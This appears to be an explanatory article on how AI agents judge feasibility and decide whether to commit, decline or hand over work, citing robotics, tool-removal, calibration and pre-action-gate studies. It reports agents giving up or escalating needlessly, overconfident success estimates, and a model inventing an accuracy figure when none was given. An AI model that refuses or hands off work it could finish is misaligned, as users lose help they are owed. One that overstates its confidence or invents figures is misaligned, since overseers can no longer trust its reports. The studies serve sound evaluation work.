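An agent that says "I can't carry that because I have no body" may be right in one deployment and wrong in another. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected language models to several robots in different ways. When the models had to direct every movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. They all did far better when they supervised a pretrained controller, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

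Walking showed a similar pattern. No model could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, but with a pretrained walking controller, models could steer a four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a simple tool, a marker it could move over the gripper's camera image to identify an object and read its distance.

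On the standard arm tasks, every model did worse using the controller than the controller did alone. Mythos Preview often overrode the controller when accepting its suggestions would have worked. But on three new tasks that the controller could not do by itself, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The success record of either the model or the controller alone would therefore be a poor guide to what the two can do together.

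### Comparing the task with the tools

A software agent's list of tools is the equivalent of a robot's skill list. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes problems that an agent can detect before it calls any tool from those that appear only once it starts work. If a user wants a file converted and the tools can read the target format but not write it, the agent can tell from the list that it can't do the conversion.

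Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents make this comparison. They had three strong models solve a set of tasks, then removed the tools that all three had used. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Going ahead and failing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

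The results improved when one model had to plan the task and identify the abilities it required before another model called any tools. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 58% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but with only 3% to 4% when it was the planner. The model could evidently notice a missing tool when the procedure required it to check. These figures cover only impossible tasks, so they don't show how many possible tasks the planner would have rejected.

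Cheng and colleagues also report that models sometimes gave the right answer without the missing tool, probably because they remembered it from a public benchmark. The number of these cases matches the number of impossible tasks that each model went ahead with, so it is unclear how many of the supposed failures were real.

### One promise, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and put the fix online by five o'clock. The agent scores 1 if it keeps a promise and −1 if it breaks one. The table shows how the checks apply to this request, using invented records.

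| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| List the required abilities | Edit the code, run the tests, publish the fix, finish by five |
| Compare them with the actual tools | The agent can edit and test, but its account can't publish |
| Narrow the promise | The agent could supply a tested fix for the customer to publish |
| Estimate success from past records | The same model and tools finished 35 of 100 similar repairs on time |
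| Apply the threshold | The break-even point is 50%, so 35% is too low |
| Commit, decline or hand over | Pass the repair to a programmer, or offer to try without promising a result |

A program should do the second check by testing the account's permissions, since the agent's description of its tools may be wrong. The fourth check matters most for an overconfident agent. GPT-5.2-Codex, on average, estimated a 0.73 chance of success for its finished repairs, but its true success rate was 0.35. An agent that relied on the 0.73 estimate would accept the job, expecting to gain 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 per promise. At the true rate, it would average 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 per promise.

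However, an agent that used the overall average would turn down every repair. The records are more useful if the developer sorts them by something known in advance, such as the size of the repair.

| Past repairs | Attempted | Succeeded | Success rate | Result of promising all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 26 | 65% | +12 |
| Large | 60 | 9 | 15% | −42 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 35% | −30 |

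If the agent promised only the small repairs, it would come out 12 ahead, but it would still break 14 promises and hand over nine large repairs that it could have finished. Sorting also leaves fewer records in each group. With 26 successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so the evidence barely supports promising small repairs.

An agent that is given its track record won't necessarily use it sensibly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict outcomes, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on each prediction or hand the case to a person. Each case included the past accuracy of such predictions. Two models tended to act once that figure passed about 54%, while four others still handed over most cases at 90%.

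The researchers then set the penalty for a wrong action at four times the penalty for a handover, so the model should act only when its chance of success is above 75%. Without being told the penalties, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62% of the time. Stating them raised this to only 64%, but also switching on reasoning raised it to 79%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the model was almost always right. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. One line of ordinary code can compare a success rate with a threshold, without making up a rate when none is given.

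### A check just before the action

An agent can pass every check at the start of a job and still make a bad commitment later. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that inspects certain actions, such as changing a flight booking or ending a support call, just before the agent takes them. Ordinary code checks facts in the records, and a separate model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. If the gate finds a problem, the agent gets an explanation and a chance to revise.

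On 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time without the gate and 72% with it. The code checks alone reached 68%, and the model's questions alone reached 57%. Sending every change back once without checking it left success at 50%, so a second try alone did not help GPT-4.1. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, random objections helped as much as real ones. The four-point gap between the full gate and the code checks alone is weak evidence of a real difference, because each airline task counts for two points and the team ran the component comparison only once.

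The gate can miss errors that nobody wrote a rule for. In a sample of 101 incorrect actions, 42 broke none of its rules, because the rules covered company policy and not what the customer had asked for. The gate also rejects only two attempts at a booking change, then lets the third through unchecked. By contrast, Anthropic withheld the ability to pay from the shopkeeper, so repeated attempts could not produce a payment.

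### Delays, needless handovers and stale lists

Every check takes time, and some of that is people's time. In a multi-step food-sorting test, KnowNo's robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. It completed 74% of the trials with help and 38% without. Whether that improvement is worth the interruptions depends on how busy the person is. Labelling the 400 scenarios for a test of this kind also took about four hours, and a developer may have to repeat the work if the robot moves to a different kind of kitchen.

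Agents also hand over work they could have finished. In *Think Before You Act*'s phone-support tasks, the main failure was giving up too early, so the gate checked for untried troubleshooting steps before letting an agent transfer a customer. With the gate, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81% of the tasks in all three attempts, up from 40%. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. In airline support, the same kind of check would have flagged 26% of the handovers in cases that agents had otherwise handled correctly, so the researchers left it off.

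A list of abilities can go out of date when someone changes a tool or a permission. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a way to update such a list after a failure. An agent identifies the entry that appears to be wrong and proposes a correction, a person approves it, and the system plans again. This catches outdated entries that cause a failure, but it would not catch a new ability missing from the list, because the agent never tries to use it. To find new abilities, the developer would have to test the tools regularly or update the list whenever the tools change.

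A check is also only as reliable as the estimate behind it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves that the extra cost of a policy for handing work to a stronger model depends on how well calibrated its estimate of success is, and identifies confident wrong predictions as the main way it fails. Asking the same model to approve its own promise may repeat the error, as the shop's chief executive did with the onion contract. Qwen3.5-122B did much better as a planner because it could compare the abilities a task needed with a list of tools. No such list can show whether a difficult repair will work. Even when Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs, the agents remained overconfident, so a developer would do better to use the record of past repairs.
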